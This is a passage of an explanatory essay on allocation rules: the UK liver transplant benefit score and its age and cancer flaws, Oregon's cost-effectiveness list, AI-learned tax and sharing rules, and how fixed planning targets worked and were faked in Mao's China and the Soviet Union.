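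The score is used for only some transplants. Emergency patients come first, and about 10% of the remaining livers go to people with less common conditions, in order of waiting time. Hospitals choose who gets livers from donors whose hearts have stopped. Going by the figures in NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme Ninety Month Review*, a little over a third of the 6,623 transplants in the scheme's first seven and a half years went to patients ranked by the score.

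The calculation starts with two survival curves. Each curve, *S*(*t*), gives the predicted share of similar patients still alive after *t* years. One assumes the patient gets this liver and the other assumes no transplant. Statisticians estimated both from past patients, using a model of the form

*S*(*t*) = *S*₀(*t*)^*h*,

where *S*₀ is the curve for a reference patient and *h* is the patient's risk compared with that person's. If 80% of reference patients survive two years, someone with twice the risk has a 64% chance, because 0.8² = 0.64.

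The area under a survival curve is the average time people live. The score is the difference between the two areas, but only up to five years:

score = ∫₀⁵ *S*(*t*) with the liver d*t* − ∫₀⁵ *S*(*t*) without a transplant d*t*.

The score counts survival only up to five years after a transplant because its developers lacked data on longer survival. So it treats a patient who would live five more years with a transplant and one who would live forty as if they would live equally long.

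### Two patients and one liver

Suppose a donated liver suits two patients, and we know exactly how long each would live with or without it. Maya is 30 and would live three more years without a transplant or 35 with one. Colin is 62 and would live one more year without a transplant or 13 with one.

| Years counted | Years Maya gains | Years Colin gains | Who gets the liver |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2 | 4 | Colin |
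| 10 | 7 | 9 | Colin |
| 15 | 12 | 12 | Tie |
| 20 | 17 | 12 | Maya |
| No limit | 32 | 12 | Maya |

Doubling the limit to ten years wouldn't help Maya. As long as both patients would outlive the limit with a transplant, the score favours whoever would die sooner without one. The real score behaves similarly. Narayanan, Wang and colleagues explain in *Does the UK's liver transplant matching algorithm systematically exclude younger patients?* (2024) that about 85% of patients survive for five years after a transplant, so predicted survival with a transplant is similar for nearly everyone. They conclude that the score mostly measures how urgently someone needs a transplant, although its designers adopted it partly to account for survival afterwards.

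Giving the liver to Colin may still be the better choice. The score compares getting this liver with never getting one, but Maya can probably wait for another. If a second liver arrives within three years, both patients can have a transplant and gain 44 years between them. If Maya gets the first liver, Colin could die before the next one arrives.

But waiting can do serious harm. PSC Support's *NLOS Review* (2025), a joint statement by seven patient organisations, quotes someone who waited more than three years and by the second year was too ill to do anything but nap on the sofa. PSC Support represents people with primary sclerosing cholangitis, a bile duct disease often diagnosed in young adults.

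### The evidence on age

In 2015 a patient group told officials that a five-year limit would underestimate what younger people stood to gain. NHS Blood and Transplant kept the limit, and the issue got little public attention until a Financial Times investigation in 2023. The newspaper reported on Sarah Meredith, a 31-year-old with cystic fibrosis who discovered by accident that a score would help decide whether she got a liver. When she asked how it worked, health officials repeatedly told her that she wouldn't understand. Her doctors couldn't override the score, and she couldn't appeal it.

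Researchers later calculated scores for 1,808 patients seen at Scotland's transplant unit. The older and younger groups had equally severe liver disease by the usual measures:

| Median prediction | Aged 25 to 49 | Aged 60 or over |
|---|---|---|
| Survival without a transplant | 861 days | 263 days |
| Survival with a transplant, up to five years | 1,573 days | 1,599 days |
| Transplant Benefit Score | 706 | 1,317 |

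Nearly all of the gap comes from the predictions of survival without a transplant. If those predictions are right, the older patients are in more immediate danger, but the researchers warned that biases in the waiting-list data might make the predictions inaccurate. They also found that some older patients could score high enough to be likely to get an offer even though their disease was too mild to meet the usual criteria for joining the list.

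Younger patients waited an average of 156 days longer for a liver than people over 60, according to a 2023 report on the website Age Discrimination Info. The liver specialist Palak Trivedi told the Financial Times that people under 45 could not score high enough to get priority, however ill they were. That was an exaggeration, because 133 people aged 17 to 39 had received livers through the score in three years, according to NHS Blood and Transplant, and another 285 had received them by other routes.

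### When cancer appeared to lengthen life

The score also had a flaw unrelated to the five-year limit. Attia, Rowe and colleagues (2023), in *Implausible algorithm output in UK liver transplantation allocation scheme*, showed that it predicted longer survival without a transplant for a patient with liver cancer than for an otherwise identical patient without cancer. For most of the scheme's first three years, patients with cancer rarely got livers through the score.

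This probably happened because the developers fitted separate models to patients with and without cancer. People with liver cancer often join the list while their livers still work fairly well. Bilirubin is a waste product that builds up as the liver fails. According to NHS Blood and Transplant, the original reference patient had a bilirubin level of 22 in the cancer model and 62 in the other. Each model could be reasonable for its own group, but comparing the same patient in both could still give absurd results.

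It might still be right to give some cancer patients lower priority. *Survival benefit from liver transplantation for patients with and without hepatocellular carcinoma*, which uses US records, concludes that transplants extended the lives of people with liver cancer, but that patients without cancer would probably have gained more. This finding is a reason to compare the groups carefully, but it does not justify assuming that a tumour protects people.

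### Deaths on the waiting list and the 2025 review

The transplant service defends the scheme mainly by arguing that it saves lives. Allen and colleagues, some of whom helped develop the score, tested it before its launch by simulating how it would have allocated past livers. *Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom* describes how they compared it with ranking patients only by survival on the list or only by survival after a transplant. Even the score's critics accept that short-term deaths on the list fell after 2018, and that death rates became similar for older and younger patients.

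Results over a longer period are less clear. Depending on the year, 6% to 12% of patients under the new scheme died or became too ill for a transplant within a year of joining the list, compared with 10% to 11% before it. The pandemic disrupted some of those years. National sharing also began on the same day as the score, so comparing results before and after can't separate their effects. Survival one year after a transplant didn't change significantly, but that is weak evidence of whether recipients will live longer overall.

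NHS Blood and Transplant has revised the score twice. In October 2022 it re-estimated the models, partly to correct the problem with cancer. In May 2023 it stopped counting whether patients without cancer were in hospital.

A larger redesign is under way. PSC Support's *NLOS*, a response to the draft of an official review in September 2025, describes recommendations for a simpler score based on need, possibly including quality of life. The score would no longer use unadjusted age. Patients could appeal and use a public tool to calculate their scores. PSC Support welcomed these proposals but complained that some changes agreed earlier had still not been made after more than five years.

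Manas (2025) reported in *Medical Director Bulletin* that the review was complete by December 2025. He named Ian Rowe, an author of the paper that exposed the cancer problem, as one of the two people who would lead its implementation. A score based on need would formally abandon the aim of maximising the benefit of each liver, but it might change the rankings less than that suggests, because the current score already measures mostly need.

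### Should a health system maximise years of life?

The efficiency argument is that a liver should go where it adds the most life, because any other rule leaves people with fewer years in total. Someone who didn't know whether they would ever need a liver, or at what age, would expect to live longest under that rule. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Ferzana (2026) simulated 500 emergency patients and found that allocating care by expected benefit produced 18% to 25% more benefit than treating those above a fixed level of risk. The simulation measured success largely by benefit, which the first rule was designed to maximise, so the result illustrates the argument more than it tests it.

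Counting all the years someone gains would help Maya, but it would leave Colin with little chance against young patients, because he would gain only 13 years even if he would die tomorrow without the liver. Some people think this is fair because he has already lived twice as long as she has (the "fair innings" argument). Others reply that his remaining years matter as much to him as hers do to her.

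Lifting the limit wouldn't help every young patient either. A disability or illness that shortens life also reduces the number of years a transplant can add, so someone like Meredith could gain points for being young and lose them for having cystic fibrosis. Poverty shortens lives too, so a system that predicted lifespans accurately enough could favour rich patients over poor ones, even if it never used their incomes.

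Adjusting for quality of life can count against disabled people, as in the earlier example of two patients who need the same drug, but it could help people who feel terrible and have years to live. Suppose a year on the waiting list counts as 0.4 of a healthy year, and a year after a transplant as 0.9. Under the five-year limit, Maya would then gain 3.3 healthy years (4.5 − 1.2) and Colin 4.1 (4.5 − 0.4). He would still get the liver, but his lead would shrink from 2 years to 0.8.

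Narayanan and colleagues are less concerned with which formula is best than with how officials choose one. Years of life are easy to add up, but it is hard to quantify other considerations, such as whether someone was born with liver disease or developed it through drinking, and no committee wants to decide how many points a drinker should lose. The researchers don't reject maximising total benefit, but they think the public should choose it democratically and officials shouldn't adopt it just because it is easy to calculate.

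### Oregon's 1990 list

Oregon tried ranking treatments by cost-effectiveness, which also accounts for what else the money could buy. It wanted to extend Medicaid, the public insurance for people on low incomes, to everyone below the poverty line and pay for this by covering fewer treatments. A state commission ranked about 1,600 pairs of conditions and treatments by their cost per quality-adjusted life year. Legislators would then fund the list from the top until the money ran out.

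The commission's draft of May 1990 put splints for jaw pain just ahead of surgery for appendicitis, which can kill. The physician David Hadorn published the figures behind these rankings in 1991:

| Treatment | Cost | Gain in quality of life | Years it lasts | Cost per quality-adjusted year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Splint for jaw pain | $98.51 | 0.16 | 5 | $123.1 |
| Removal of an inflamed appendix | $5,744 | 0.97 | 48 | $123.4 |

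Oregon could pay for 58 splints for the price of one appendix operation. The formula adds up the small improvements in 58 people's lives, and the total is worth about as much as saving one person. Most people disagree, and feel a particular duty to help someone who will otherwise die. Hadorn, following earlier writers, called this duty the "rule of rescue."

Defenders of cost-effectiveness blamed the data, and many of the commission's estimates were crude. But better data wouldn't necessarily have put the operation first. If splints had cost half as much, the formula would have ranked them even further ahead. The ranking would have affected patients only if the funding cutoff had fallen between the two treatments, which the method allowed.

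The commission abandoned the draft. It sorted treatments into 17 categories, with those that prevent death and lead to full recovery near the top, then moved individual treatments by hand where the order seemed wrong. In 1992 the federal government rejected the new plan as discriminating against disabled people, because the rankings still relied partly on a telephone survey about quality of life. Officials argued that people without a disability tend to underestimate how good life with one can be. Oregon removed the survey results, won approval in 1993 and began using a revised list in 1994.

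Federal law has since restricted such calculations more widely. The Affordable Care Act of 2010 bars Medicare, the public insurance for older people, from using a cost per quality-adjusted life year as a threshold for deciding what to cover. A 2024 rule on disability discrimination forbids health programmes that receive federal money to deny or limit care by using measures that place a lower value on extending a disabled person's life.

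## Tax and sharing rules learned in simulated economies

Oregon's commission could tell from the list its formula produced that the formula was wrong. A government can't check a new income tax that way, because people may respond by working less or by moving income from one year to another. Two research teams have used AI to search for good redistribution rules by trial and error, one in a simulated economy and the other in a game with real players. The AI's tax beat a standard formula from economics by up to 12%, but the simulated economy had only four workers. In the game, most people preferred the AI's sharing rule to three traditional ones.

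### How the AI Economist learns a tax

Zheng, Trott and colleagues (2022), in *The AI Economist*, built a small simulated world called Gather-Trade-Build. Four or ten workers move around a grid and collect wood and stone, which they can sell to each other or use to build houses. A house earns its builder between 10 and 30 coins, depending on the builder's skill. Every action also takes effort, and each worker tries to maximise

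(*C*^(1−*η*) − 1)/(1 − *η*) − *L*,

where *C* is the worker's coins and *L* is the effort spent so far. The researchers set *η* at 0.23, which makes each extra coin worth slightly less than the last.

A simulation run lasts ten tax years. At the start of each year, a planner picks a tax rate for each of seven income brackets, and at the end of the year the workers share the revenue equally. The planner can see what workers own and earn but not how skilled they are, so, like a real tax authority, it can't tax ability directly.

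The workers and the planner are neural networks that learn by reinforcement: they try actions and become more likely to repeat those that score well. Learning at the same time makes this unstable. The planner keeps changing the tax that workers are getting used to, and it may blame a good tax for the mistakes of workers who haven't learned their jobs. Beginners who face high taxes may also learn that work never pays, and stop. The researchers therefore trained them in stages:

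1. The workers learn to earn a living without taxes, while the cost of effort gradually rises.
2. They face random taxes, with a cap on the rates that starts at 10% and rises, so that they learn to respond to many different taxes.
3. The planner starts choosing rates that raise its own score, and the workers keep adapting.

The workers specialised without being told to. The less skilled ones gathered materials and sold them to the most skilled one, who built the houses.

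### Equality multiplied by productivity

One of the two objectives the researchers tried for the planner multiplies equality by productivity. Productivity is the total number of coins, and equality is 1 minus the Gini coefficient, rescaled so that it is 0 when one worker has everything. An economy with equality of 0.9 and productivity of 100 scores 90, while one with equality of 0.6 and productivity of 160 scores 96, so the objective favors the less equal economy.

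If each economy had only two workers, they would have 45 and 55 coins in the first and 48 and 112 in the second. The second economy scores higher, and its poorer worker has slightly more coins. With two workers, the higher-scoring economy is always the one where the poorer worker has more, because the score is twice that worker's coins. With four workers, the poorest one's coins count double, the next one's count 1.33 times, the next one's 0.67 times and the richest one's not at all. Reducing the richest worker's coins without giving them to anyone else therefore leaves the score unchanged. The richest worker affects the score only by paying taxes and buying from the others.

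The product also does not measure effort. If everyone in the second economy worked twice as long to produce the same 160 coins, its score would still be 96.

The other objective does count effort. It averages the workers' own scores, giving a worker with half the income twice the weight. Because the weights always add up to 1, the planner's score can fall when one worker gets richer and nobody gets poorer. Suppose one worker has 100 coins and another has 1,000. Leaving effort aside, the planner's score is about 64. If the richer worker's holdings grow to 10,000 while the poorer one still has 100, more of the weight shifts to the poorer worker and the score falls to about 59.

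### Comparing it with the standard formula

The main rival was a formula that the economist Emmanuel Saez published in 2001. It sets the tax rate at each income level to

*τ* = (1 − *G*)/(1 − *G* + *αe*).

*G* is how much the planner values an extra coin for people above that income, compared with one for the average person. *α* is larger when many people earn about that much and few earn more. The elasticity, *e*, is the percentage by which people's income rises when the share they keep after tax rises by 1%.

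The tax rate depends heavily on the elasticity *e*. If *G* is 0.2 and *α* is 2, the rate is 31% when *e* is 0.87 and 12% when *e* is 3.

In a simple economy where 100 workers each decide once how much to work and never trade, the AI planner learned almost the same taxes as the formula. This is a good check on the method, since the formula is known to be the best possible there. In Gather-Trade-Build, where workers trade, the AI did better. These are its gains over the formula on one of the two maps:

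| Workers | Weighted average of workers' scores | Equality × productivity |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 8% | 12% |
| 10 | 2% | 8.6% |

The project's first paper, *The AI Economist* (Zheng, Trott and colleagues, 2020), reported a larger gain, 16%, in equality times productivity. For that version, the team estimated the elasticity from the workers' incomes, as an economist would with real data. For the 2021 version, they tried many elasticities and gave the formula whichever one worked best. This made the formula harder to beat, which probably accounts for much of the drop from 16% to 12%, although the team also trained the later models for longer and doesn't explain the change.

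In the four-worker economy, the estimated elasticity was 0.87, but Saez's formula worked best with a value of 3. Trade explains much of that gap. Only the best builder earns enough to reach the bracket from 204 to 510 coins. When the planner raises the rate there, the builder buys less wood and stone, prices fall, and the two least skilled workers earn less, although their incomes are far below the bracket. The formula assumes that one person's response to a tax doesn't affect anyone else's income. Showing how that assumption can fail is more useful than the 12%, because it doesn't depend on the exact numbers in the simulation.

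The taxes would be hard to defend in an election. In the four-worker economy, the planner set its highest rates on income between 39 and 160 coins and its lowest on the brackets on either side. The brackets copy American ones, with a coin standing for $1,000, so the middle class would face the highest rates. Zheng and colleagues write that these schedules cannot be explained intuitively.

The planner's tax rates also change with the map. On one map, water separates an area with wood and stone from an area with only stone. When the two most skilled workers live in the area with both resources, the planner taxes high incomes at lower rates than low ones. When they live in the other area, it taxes high incomes at higher rates.

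### How the workers avoided tax

The best-paid workers learned to pay less tax by earning a lot in some years and little in others. Suppose the rate is 40% on the first 100 coins a year and 10% on anything above that. A worker who earns 100 coins in each of two years pays 80 in tax. One who earns 200 in the first year and nothing in the second pays 40 + 10 = 50.

This works only when the rate falls as income rises. With the two rates swapped, the steady worker would pay 20 and the other would pay 50. The simulated workers didn't use the trick under the US-style tax, whose rates always rise with income.

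The AI planner lost some revenue this way but still collected more than the alternatives. A real government could instead tax people's average income over several years, but the researchers let the planner choose only the rates for fixed brackets. The workers could change when they earned their income but couldn't hide it from the planner.

### From simulated workers to real people

In 2020 the team tested one of its taxes on people recruited online and paid about $20 an hour. They played in groups of four for five minutes at a time, and couldn't trade because the researchers found no trading screen that was easy enough to use. The researchers also cut the income brackets to a third of their size because people produced less than the simulated workers. The AI's tax did about as well as Saez's formula on equality times productivity, and better on the weighted average. Some players blocked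 others from reaching wood and stone, or trapped them in corners. The economy in the test was much simpler than the one the planner trained in, and the team left the test out of the later versions.

Newer simulations are larger. TaxAI, described in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026), has up to 10,000 households and uses American data to set its starting conditions. In 2025 Mi and colleagues used it to train a planner whose taxes produced four times as much output per person as Saez's formula and nineteen times as much as the actual US federal schedule. No change in tax rates could make Americans nineteen times as productive, so the result is better evidence of a fault in the simulation than of a good tax. Starting from real data doesn't ensure that simulated households will respond realistically to a tax nobody has tried.

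Some simulated households have matched patterns in how real people spend. In a 2025 model by Kaplowitz, which Rawat also describes, households learn from experience how much to save. Among real unemployed people, those who had few assets beforehand spent about 50 cents of each extra dollar of stimulus money, and those with more assets spent about 34 cents. The simulated households showed a gap of roughly that size, and like real ones they kept spending less after a spell of unemployment. But nobody has shown that such a model can predict the response to a new tax.

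*Hierarchical Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Group Tax Game* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2026) simulates several governments, each with its own households, competing for capital that can move to wherever the tax is lower. Any plan to tax wealth worldwide would face this problem. With two governments, the paper's training method produced a 5.0% lower income Gini and 4.1% higher output than another learning method, but the comparison didn't include any real tax.

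The simulated governments maximise equality multiplied by the logarithm of output, which keeps the numbers small enough for stable training. Using the logarithm can change which economy ranks higher. Without it, an economy with equality of 0.9 and output of 100 scores 90, and one with equality of 0.6 and output of 160 scores 96. With it, they score 4.1 and 3.0, so the more equal economy ranks higher. If the programmers counted output in hundreds, the scores would be 0 and 0.28, and the less equal economy would rank higher again.

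Language models could also simulate the taxpayers, and might imitate human habits better than simulated workers that only maximise a formula. But Le and colleagues' language-model agents predicted the effects of policies less well than a single prompt did. Researchers would need to test any model of taxpayers against real responses, such as how much more Danes saved after their wealth tax fell.

The AI Economist team tried to use more real data in *Building a Foundation for Data-Driven, Interpretable, and Robust Policy Design* (2021), but warned that it doesn't endorse using the learned policies in actual policymaking.

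### A sharing rule that people voted for

In *Human-centred mechanism design with Democratic AI*, Koster, Balaguer and colleagues (2022) trained an AI system to find a sharing rule that people would vote for, instead of writing down a formula for a good society.

Four people play an investment game. In each round one of them gets 10 coins, and the other three get the same smaller amount, or 10 each in the equal version. Players decide how many coins to put into a common fund, which grows by 60%, and a rule then divides the fund among them. Suppose the rich player puts in 5 of 10 coins, and three poorer players put in both of their 2 coins. The fund grows from 11 coins to 17.6, and the three traditional rules divide it like this:

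| Rule | Basis for sharing | Rich player gets | Each poorer player gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict egalitarian | Equal shares | 4.4 | 4.4 |
| Libertarian | Coins contributed | 8.0 | 3.2 |
| Liberal egalitarian | Fraction of own coins contributed | 2.5 | 5.0 |

Each rule has a drawback. With equal shares, a player gets back only 0.4 coins for every coin put in, so people contribute less as the game goes on. The libertarian rule encourages everyone to contribute but preserves the initial inequality. The liberal egalitarian rule rewards poorer players for giving what they can, but here the rich player puts in 5 coins and gets back 2.5. Rich players in the experiment contributed little under this rule, which left less to share.

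The researchers trained neural networks to imitate how people had played in about 4,000 pilot sessions. These simulated players voted according to how much each rule paid them relative to their starting coins. A second system then searched for the rule that won the most simulated votes. The researchers tried that rule on new people, added the results to the training data and repeated the process.

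Real players then tried the AI's rule and a rival for ten rounds each and voted on which to use for a final round of play, with money at stake. Altogether, 4,776 people took part in the three main experiments, and the researchers recruited more for a contest against human referees:

| Rival to the AI's rule | Voters | Share preferring the AI's rule |
|---|---|---|
| Strict egalitarian | 776 | 66.2% |
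| Libertarian | 740 | 60.8% |
| Liberal egalitarian | 1,744 | 54.5% |
| AI rule trained on purely self-interested simulated players | 736 | 57.2% |
| People trained to share out the fund | 244 | 62.4% |

The winning rule resembles the liberal egalitarian one, but returns almost nothing to players who contribute less than about half their coins. It therefore helps players who start with little and punishes those who live off others' contributions. *Deep mechanism design*, a 2025 review of such research, notes that people in these games will pay to punish players who don't cooperate.

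In the two most unequal versions of the game, 47.4% of players preferred the AI's rule to the liberal egalitarian rule, which is too close to half to show that either was more popular.

The AI Economist may have the same weakness as the rule trained on self-interested players, because its simulated workers are all self-interested too. When players started with unequal funds, that rule paid mostly the three poorer players and gave little to the rich one. Real rich players soon stopped contributing, which left everyone worse off, including the poor majority. Zheng and colleagues argue that people are likely to behave rationally about taxes because the stakes are high and they make the decision every year. The stakes in the investment game were only a few pounds, but its players also made their decision repeatedly, and the self-interested model was still inaccurate.

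### When the majority is not poor

Koster and colleagues worry that a system trained to win votes could favour "the many at the expense of the few." The problem is mild in their game because there are three poorer players for each rich one. But only about one person in ten worldwide lives in extreme poverty, so a rule that paid the middle and left out the poorest could easily win a worldwide vote on how to share a fund.

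The researchers suggest adding protections for minorities to the objective, much as laws protect them from elected governments. Someone would then have to decide which minorities to protect and how strongly, and deciding this by simple majority vote would again let the majority overrule minorities. Their experiment gave minorities some protection through a lottery. If three players voted for one rule and one for another, the group had a 25% chance of playing under the minority's choice. A lottery works for a short game, but few people would want to choose a country's tax system this way.

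People who disagree about the objective could also choose from a range of policies. Rawat describes JUSTICE, a 2025 climate model by Biswas and colleagues that trains 100 policies, each giving a different weight to limiting warming and to economic output. It keeps the policies that no other policy beats on both. A tax planner could do the same with equality and output. Voters could then choose between a policy with equality of 0.9 and output of 100 and one with equality of 0.6 and output of 160, instead of accepting whichever a formula ranked higher. The reliability of these figures would depend on the simulation used to produce them.

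If governments had to agree on the choice, how they negotiated would also matter. Zhang and colleagues (2025), also in Rawat's survey, simulated regions bargaining over emissions with no authority above them. Two negotiating procedures led to materially different economic and climate outcomes in the same underlying economy. The researchers warned that a uniform border tariff, one way of enforcing a deal, could act as a carbon tax on developing regions.

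Neither of the original teams wants AI to make these decisions alone. Koster and colleagues reject "AI government" and would have elected representatives put policies into practice. Zheng and colleagues fear that someone could use a future version of their system to increase inequality and blame the AI for the result, so they want the code open to inspection. Open code would let outsiders notice that a logarithm had changed the ranking, but it wouldn't give them the power to remove the logarithm.

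A parliament can choose the objective for a national tax, and voters can replace the parliament. If a tax on Belgians paid for transfers in Malawi, no parliament would answer to both the Belgians who paid and the Malawians who received the money.

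## China and the Soviet Union: planning by fixed targets

No government today could tax Belgians to pay Malawians, but in the late 1950s China's government could take grain from any village and send it anywhere in the country. It set each region's grain quota in advance from past harvests, and did not lower the quotas when the 1959 harvest fell. Between 16.5 and 45 million people died in the famine of 1959 to 1961, although the countryside as a whole had enough food to keep everyone alive. The quota rule may explain about a third to two fifths of the deaths. AI could now supply much of the information the planners lacked, but some planners kept to their targets even when they knew the facts.

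### How the grain quotas worked

By the late 1950s Chinese peasants worked on collective farms and ate in communal kitchens. The government had banned private grain stores and private markets, and it stopped people from moving away. Villagers therefore depended on whatever grain their collective had left after the state took its share for cities, exports and reserves.

Meng, Qian and Yared (2015), in *The Institutional Causes of China’s Great Famine, 1959-1961*, explain how planners set that share. At the start of the year, they estimated each region's harvest and subtracted what its people would need for food and seed. The region owed the difference, whatever it actually harvested:

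quota = expected harvest − local needs

food left = actual harvest − quota = local needs − (expected harvest − actual harvest)

So for every tonne by which the harvest fell short of the estimate, the region had a tonne less than it needed.

The estimates were also out of date. Officials often took more than a year to verify a harvest, so a quota usually reflected harvests from two or more years earlier. A committee of about seven people made nearly all procurement decisions, and most rural areas had no telephone or telegraph links. In 1958 a political purge sent many of the government's statisticians away for "re-education."

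Adjusting quotas to match reported harvests would have rewarded local leaders for under-reporting their crops. Leaders often did this anyway so that their villages could keep more, much as people applying for cash in Togo might change how they use their phones. A fixed quota removed that incentive, but it also meant that an honest report of a bad harvest could not lower the quota.

### Two regions and a city

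Meng and colleagues illustrate the danger with two farming regions and a city. Each has the same population and needs 100 tons of food to survive. Region A has better land than region B, and the city grows nothing. One year in five, both harvests fall by 20%.

On average, A harvests 240 tons and B 163, which is enough for all three places to have about 134 tons. The planners therefore take 106 tons from A and 29 from B every year and send them to the city. The figures are rounded:

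| | Region A | Region B | City |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal harvest | 250 | 170 | 0 |
| Food in a normal year | 144 | 141 | 134 |
| Bad harvest | 200 | 136 | 0 |
| Food in a bad year | 94 | 107 | 134 |
| Food in a bad year if shared equally | 112 | 112 | 112 |

In a bad year, the country has 336 tons and needs only 300, so there is enough for everyone. People still starve in region A, even though it grows far more than region B, because its harvest is 40 tons below the planners' estimate, while B's is 27 tons below.

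The planners could have prevented this by taking 44% of A's harvest and 18% of B's instead of fixed amounts. All three places would then have had 112 tons in a bad year. But the planners would have needed to know how much each region had harvested, and local leaders would again have gained by under-reporting it.

### Enough food in the wrong places

In the 19 provinces the researchers studied, grain production fell from 142 million tons in 1958 to 123 million in 1959, while the state's share rose from 19% to 24%. The grain left in the countryside still averaged 2,329 calories per person a day. The researchers estimated that people needed an average of 804 calories to survive and 1,871 for heavy work and healthy child growth. The survival estimate is uncertain because there is little evidence about the minimum people can live on. Some of the grain also had to be kept for seed, but the average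 supply was well above even the higher estimate.

So food must have been very unevenly distributed within the countryside. In ordinary years, death rates had no clear relationship with how much grain a province grew per person. In the first two years of the famine, provinces that grew more per person had higher death rates. Official harvest figures from those years are unreliable, so the researchers estimated production from weather, soil, land area and population. They found a similar pattern across counties, using the number of survivors of each age in the 1990 census.

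To estimate how many deaths the quota rule caused, the researchers reconstructed the harvest that planners would have expected in each province and compared it with the actual one. Provinces with larger shortfalls had more deaths. This relationship accounts for 32% to 43% of all famine deaths, and the lowest figure adjusts for political radicalism. The researchers call this calculation crude. Their model also suggests that there would have been hardly any extra deaths if every province had faced the average shortfall, about 15 kilograms a person.

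China kept the quota system after the famine but cut the share of the harvest it took from almost 30% at the peak to about 10% by 1965. Harvests fell again in later years, though never as sharply, and there was no further famine. Qian explains in Broadstreet's *A Tale of Two Famines* that the earlier quotas were meant to take the entire surplus, so peasants had no savings to fall back on. A planner who expects to make mistakes can leave people a reserve, but then has less to distribute.

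### False reports and political pressure

Other researchers put more of the blame on officials' false reports to the government. In 1958 Mao Zedong, China's leader, launched the Great Leap Forward, a campaign for very rapid growth, and local officials competed to report enormous harvests. *Information Distortion in Hierarchical Organizations* (Fan, Xiong and Zhou, 2016) lists 22 provinces that all exaggerated their grain output that year. Jilin exaggerated least, by 13%, while Shandong reported about four times its real harvest. One claim for rice in Guangdong works out at about 450 tonnes a hectare, which is impossible.

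Mao worried about what to do with so much grain and proposed planting less. The area sown with grain fell by 9% in 1959. That year China also exported a record 4.16 million tons of grain, enough to provide about 22 million people with 1,871 calories a day for a year.

Fan and colleagues argue that the central government didn't realise how widespread the famine was until it had lasted two years. Their evidence is that provincial officials were already selling more grain back to peasants in the worst-hit provinces in 1959, while the central government didn't start favouring those provinces until 1961. This delay doesn't necessarily show that the central government was unaware, because a government that knew about the famine but put exports first would have behaved the same way. In July 1959 the defence minister, Peng Dehuai, had warned other leaders about a possible famine, and they did not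 reduce procurement.

The government also set targets for how much grain each hectare should produce. These targets depended on a county's location, so similar counties near a boundary could have very different ones. *Radical Target Setting and China's Great Famine* (Liu and Zhou, 2017) uses these differences to estimate the targets' effects. Higher targets led to more procurement and more deaths. An increase of one standard deviation in the target raised the 1960 death rate by 18 per 1,000 people.

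These explanations are compatible with the one based on quotas, because exaggerated harvest reports would lead planners to expect more grain. Meng and colleagues argue that rigid quotas were still necessary to produce the pattern of deaths, since a flexible system would have taken less after a bad harvest. It would have done so only if the planners had learned how bad the harvest was, and in 1959 many officials were still reporting high yields.

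### How Soviet managers met their targets

The Soviet Union set output targets for factories and farms, and a manager's pay and career depended on meeting them. Missing a monthly target by 1% typically cost a factory director a bonus worth 20% to 50% of basic salary. Harrison (2010), in *Forging Success*, uses records of 59 trials and 88 party investigations to show what some managers did when they were about to miss a target:

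- In September 1943 a tank factory in Cheliabinsk was behind schedule, so it reported tanks that it hadn't finished and built them the following month. The ministry awarded it third prize in a national competition, and its workers grumbled because they knew the prize was undeserved.
- At the end of 1960, officials in the same city accepted 36 apartment blocks as complete although they lacked floors, plaster, water or heating. Some had no roof.
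- In Ukraine, farms sold the state 2,000 tons of potatoes for delivery the following spring, then had none to deliver. They had to buy the missing potatoes back on paper at more than twice the price, which cost them 720,000 rubles. The records showed that both the farms and the state buyers had met their plans.
- Farms near Kalinin sent people to buy butter in city shops, then sold it to the state as their own.

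The largest scandal concerned meat. Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, wanted the country to match American meat consumption, and the party chief of Riazan province promised an enormous increase. The province slaughtered its herds and counted some meat more than once, and other provinces made similar promises. Reported deliveries rose sharply for a while, but the meat didn't reach consumers. The party chief shot himself when the scheme collapsed.

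The average fraud in Harrison's records covered 22% to 25% of the target. That probably overstates the typical size, because small exaggerations were common and rarely led to a trial. The managers behind the most elaborate farm schemes made relatively little money from them, and seem to have been protecting their own careers and those of local party leaders.

### When the output was real

A target can also do harm when people meet it honestly. Soviet whaling fleets had targets for how much they caught and processed, and crews who met them earned bonuses of 25% to 60% of their pay. Planners often set each year's target at what the fleet had achieved the year before, so a good season made the next target harder to meet. Ivashchenko and Clapham estimate in *Too Much Is Never Enough* that the fleets killed about 534,000 whales and hid almost 180,000 of them from the international commission that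 set catch limits. In two Antarctic seasons, two fleets took 25,000 humpbacks. Whaling stations in Australia and New Zealand had to close because too few whales were left.

People on the ships knew what was happening. Scientists wrote in 1962 that three humpback populations were almost wiped out. In 1966 the *Dalniy Vostok* fleet caught 6,006 whales, 4,391 of them illegally, and still missed its target. Two years later its inspectors received two telegrams at once, one saying that illegal whaling was unacceptable and the other suggesting raising the target by 12,000 tons. When the inspectors enforced the rules, the fleet caught nothing for three days. After the ministry sent instructions, the inspectors agreed to help the fleet meet its target.

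Other countries also hunted too many whales, and Japan falsified some of its records too, so planning wasn't the only cause. But a private whaling company would eventually have had to stop when whales became so scarce that the catch no longer covered fuel costs, while a Soviet fleet could keep going as long as the state wanted the output.

### How a plan can produce prices

Some Soviet economists wanted to replace crude output targets with mathematics. In 1938 the government's plywood trust asked the mathematician Leonid Kantorovich how to distribute raw materials to get the most output, according to a biography on Econlib. His answer became linear programming, a method for finding the largest value of a sum when several limits apply. Kantorovich's *Mathematical Methods of Organizing and Planning Production* (1939) applied the method to problems such as moving freight and dividing up farmland.

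Suppose a factory has 80 tonnes of wood and 100 hours of machine time:

| Product | Wood | Machine time | Value to the planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panel | 1 tonne | 2 hours | 5 points |
| Crate | 2 tonnes | 1 hour | 4 points |

The best plan is 40 panels and 20 crates, which uses all the wood and all the machine time and scores 280 points. The plan also implies a price for each resource. If a tonne of wood is worth *p* points and an hour *q* points, the resources in each product must be worth as much as the product:

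*p* + 2*q* = 5

2*p* + *q* = 4

So wood is worth 1 point a tonne and machine time 2 points an hour. An extra tonne of wood would raise the factory's score to 281, and an extra hour of machine time would raise it to 282. Kantorovich called such values "resolving multipliers."

They also let people make good decisions without seeing the whole plan. The manager can reject a proposed door that needs one tonne and one hour and is worth 2 points, because those resources are worth 3 points elsewhere. The plan to end extreme poverty contains a similar price. If it leaves 1% of people below the line, an extra dollar would reduce the total shortfall by about one cent.

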